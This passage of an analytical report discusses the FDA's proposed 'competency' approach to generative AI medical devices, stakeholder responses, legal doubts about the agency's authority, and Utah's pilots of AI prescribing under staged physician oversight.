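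Replacing the model behind a product is a little like sending a new doctor to work with the old one's licence. The maker can repeat the tests after each update, which is easier with software than with people, but only if it knows that the supplier changed something. The spread of mistakes is harder to deal with, because a flaw in one model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it at once, whereas two doctors rarely share exactly the same blind spot. A product as good as a median doctor could therefore do more damage than the doctor before anyone noticed, so FDA might reasonably want the product to be better.

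Digital Health Insights adds that it's unclear how the "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability for harm. A patient can sue a doctor for falling below the standard of care, and fear of a lawsuit presumably makes some doctors more careful. That threat can't directly deter a model, so any such pressure has to work through the company.

The difference in scope matters most for regulation by stated purpose. An American medical licence generally covers all of medicine, and doctors decide what they are competent to do. FDA would choose a product's tests according to its intended purpose, so the maker's description would still largely determine what was tested. The insulin program would be tested on insulin. If its users began asking about chest pain, the tests might check that it recognises an emergency and stays within its role, but they wouldn't show whether its advice on heart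 disease was good.

### Businesses, patients and clinicians respond

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice varies widely. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging products by how independently they act and how much harm they could cause. But it wants FDA to use the table to decide what evidence and risk controls a device needs, not as a new classification system. It worries that a small difference in where a product falls in the table could bring much heavier requirements, leading companies to design around the table's boundaries instead of the risks.

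That is a fair concern, since companies already write their statements of purpose with the existing boundaries in mind. However, the Chamber also asks for objective criteria for placing products in the table. These would make decisions more consistent, but they would also give companies a more precise boundary to design around.

The Chamber opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts software that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment with software that recommends changing medication immediately. A doctor later checks the information from the first kind, but FDA's concern still applies to the second, because a patient alone at home is less able than a nurse to recognise a bad recommendation.

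The Chamber prefers tests of whether a product performs specific tasks safely, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It objects to the word "competency" because it suggests human-like general ability. Much of what the Chamber proposes could use the same tests as a competency assessment, so its objection is largely to the analogy with humans. The objection is useful because a hospital told that a product has "passed its boards" may trust it with tasks nobody tested it on.

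Device makers gave MedTech Dive mixed reactions to the paper in September. UpDoc's chief executive praised it, while the head of Aidoc, which makes AI for radiology, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies were concentrating on products such as administrative software until FDA clarifies its requirements. If she is right, stricter tests for devices could encourage more companies to avoid making them.

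Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

Earlier consultations suggest that it will be hard to negotiate less testing before clearance in exchange for more monitoring afterward. When FDA asked about monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, 24x7 reports. Manufacturers would also like faster clearance, but many have resisted the monitoring duties that would have to replace the earlier testing. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque,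 2025) reports that the device lobby AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures.

### Doubts about FDA's authority

Lenz thinks the proposed testing before sale fits within FDA's existing procedures, but the monitoring may require new powers. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release. A generative AI product's performance may drift without a distinct change, so it isn't clear what would trigger those checks. She also notes that FDA has previously offered to let later data make up for uncertainty at authorisation, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

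Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Comparing these devices to doctors makes the problem worse for FDA, because states license doctors while FDA regulates products. If FDA describes its test as something like a medical licence, critics can reply that licensing is the states' job. FDA can answer that it would still be testing a device. Since the end of *Chevron*, it would be safer for FDA to base its argument on the product's safety and effectiveness than on its resemblance to a physician.

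The FDA may develop a policy through individual decisions before writing it down. Covington points out that the agency began authorising plans for future changes to AI devices in 2020, several years before Congress expressly gave it that power. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting software do work that normally requires a licensed professional. An AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit under a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The state already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

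Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens in stages, as it does for a new doctor:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions after the AI has made them |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

In the FDA's table, the system would move from supervised towards autonomous action as it treated more patients. The potential harm would stay fairly low, because a poor choice of acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong dose of insulin. Renewing medication for a chronic condition could be riskier, even though a doctor first chose the drug, because the patient's kidney function or other prescriptions may have changed since.

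The staged review resembles medical training, but 500 patients is a small sample for software that could treat many thousands. Even if the physicians found no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170. That may be acceptable for acne, where the treatments are few and a rash is easy to notice. The same record would be weak evidence for letting an AI prescribe heart medication, but a company seeking permission to do so could cite Utah as a precedent.
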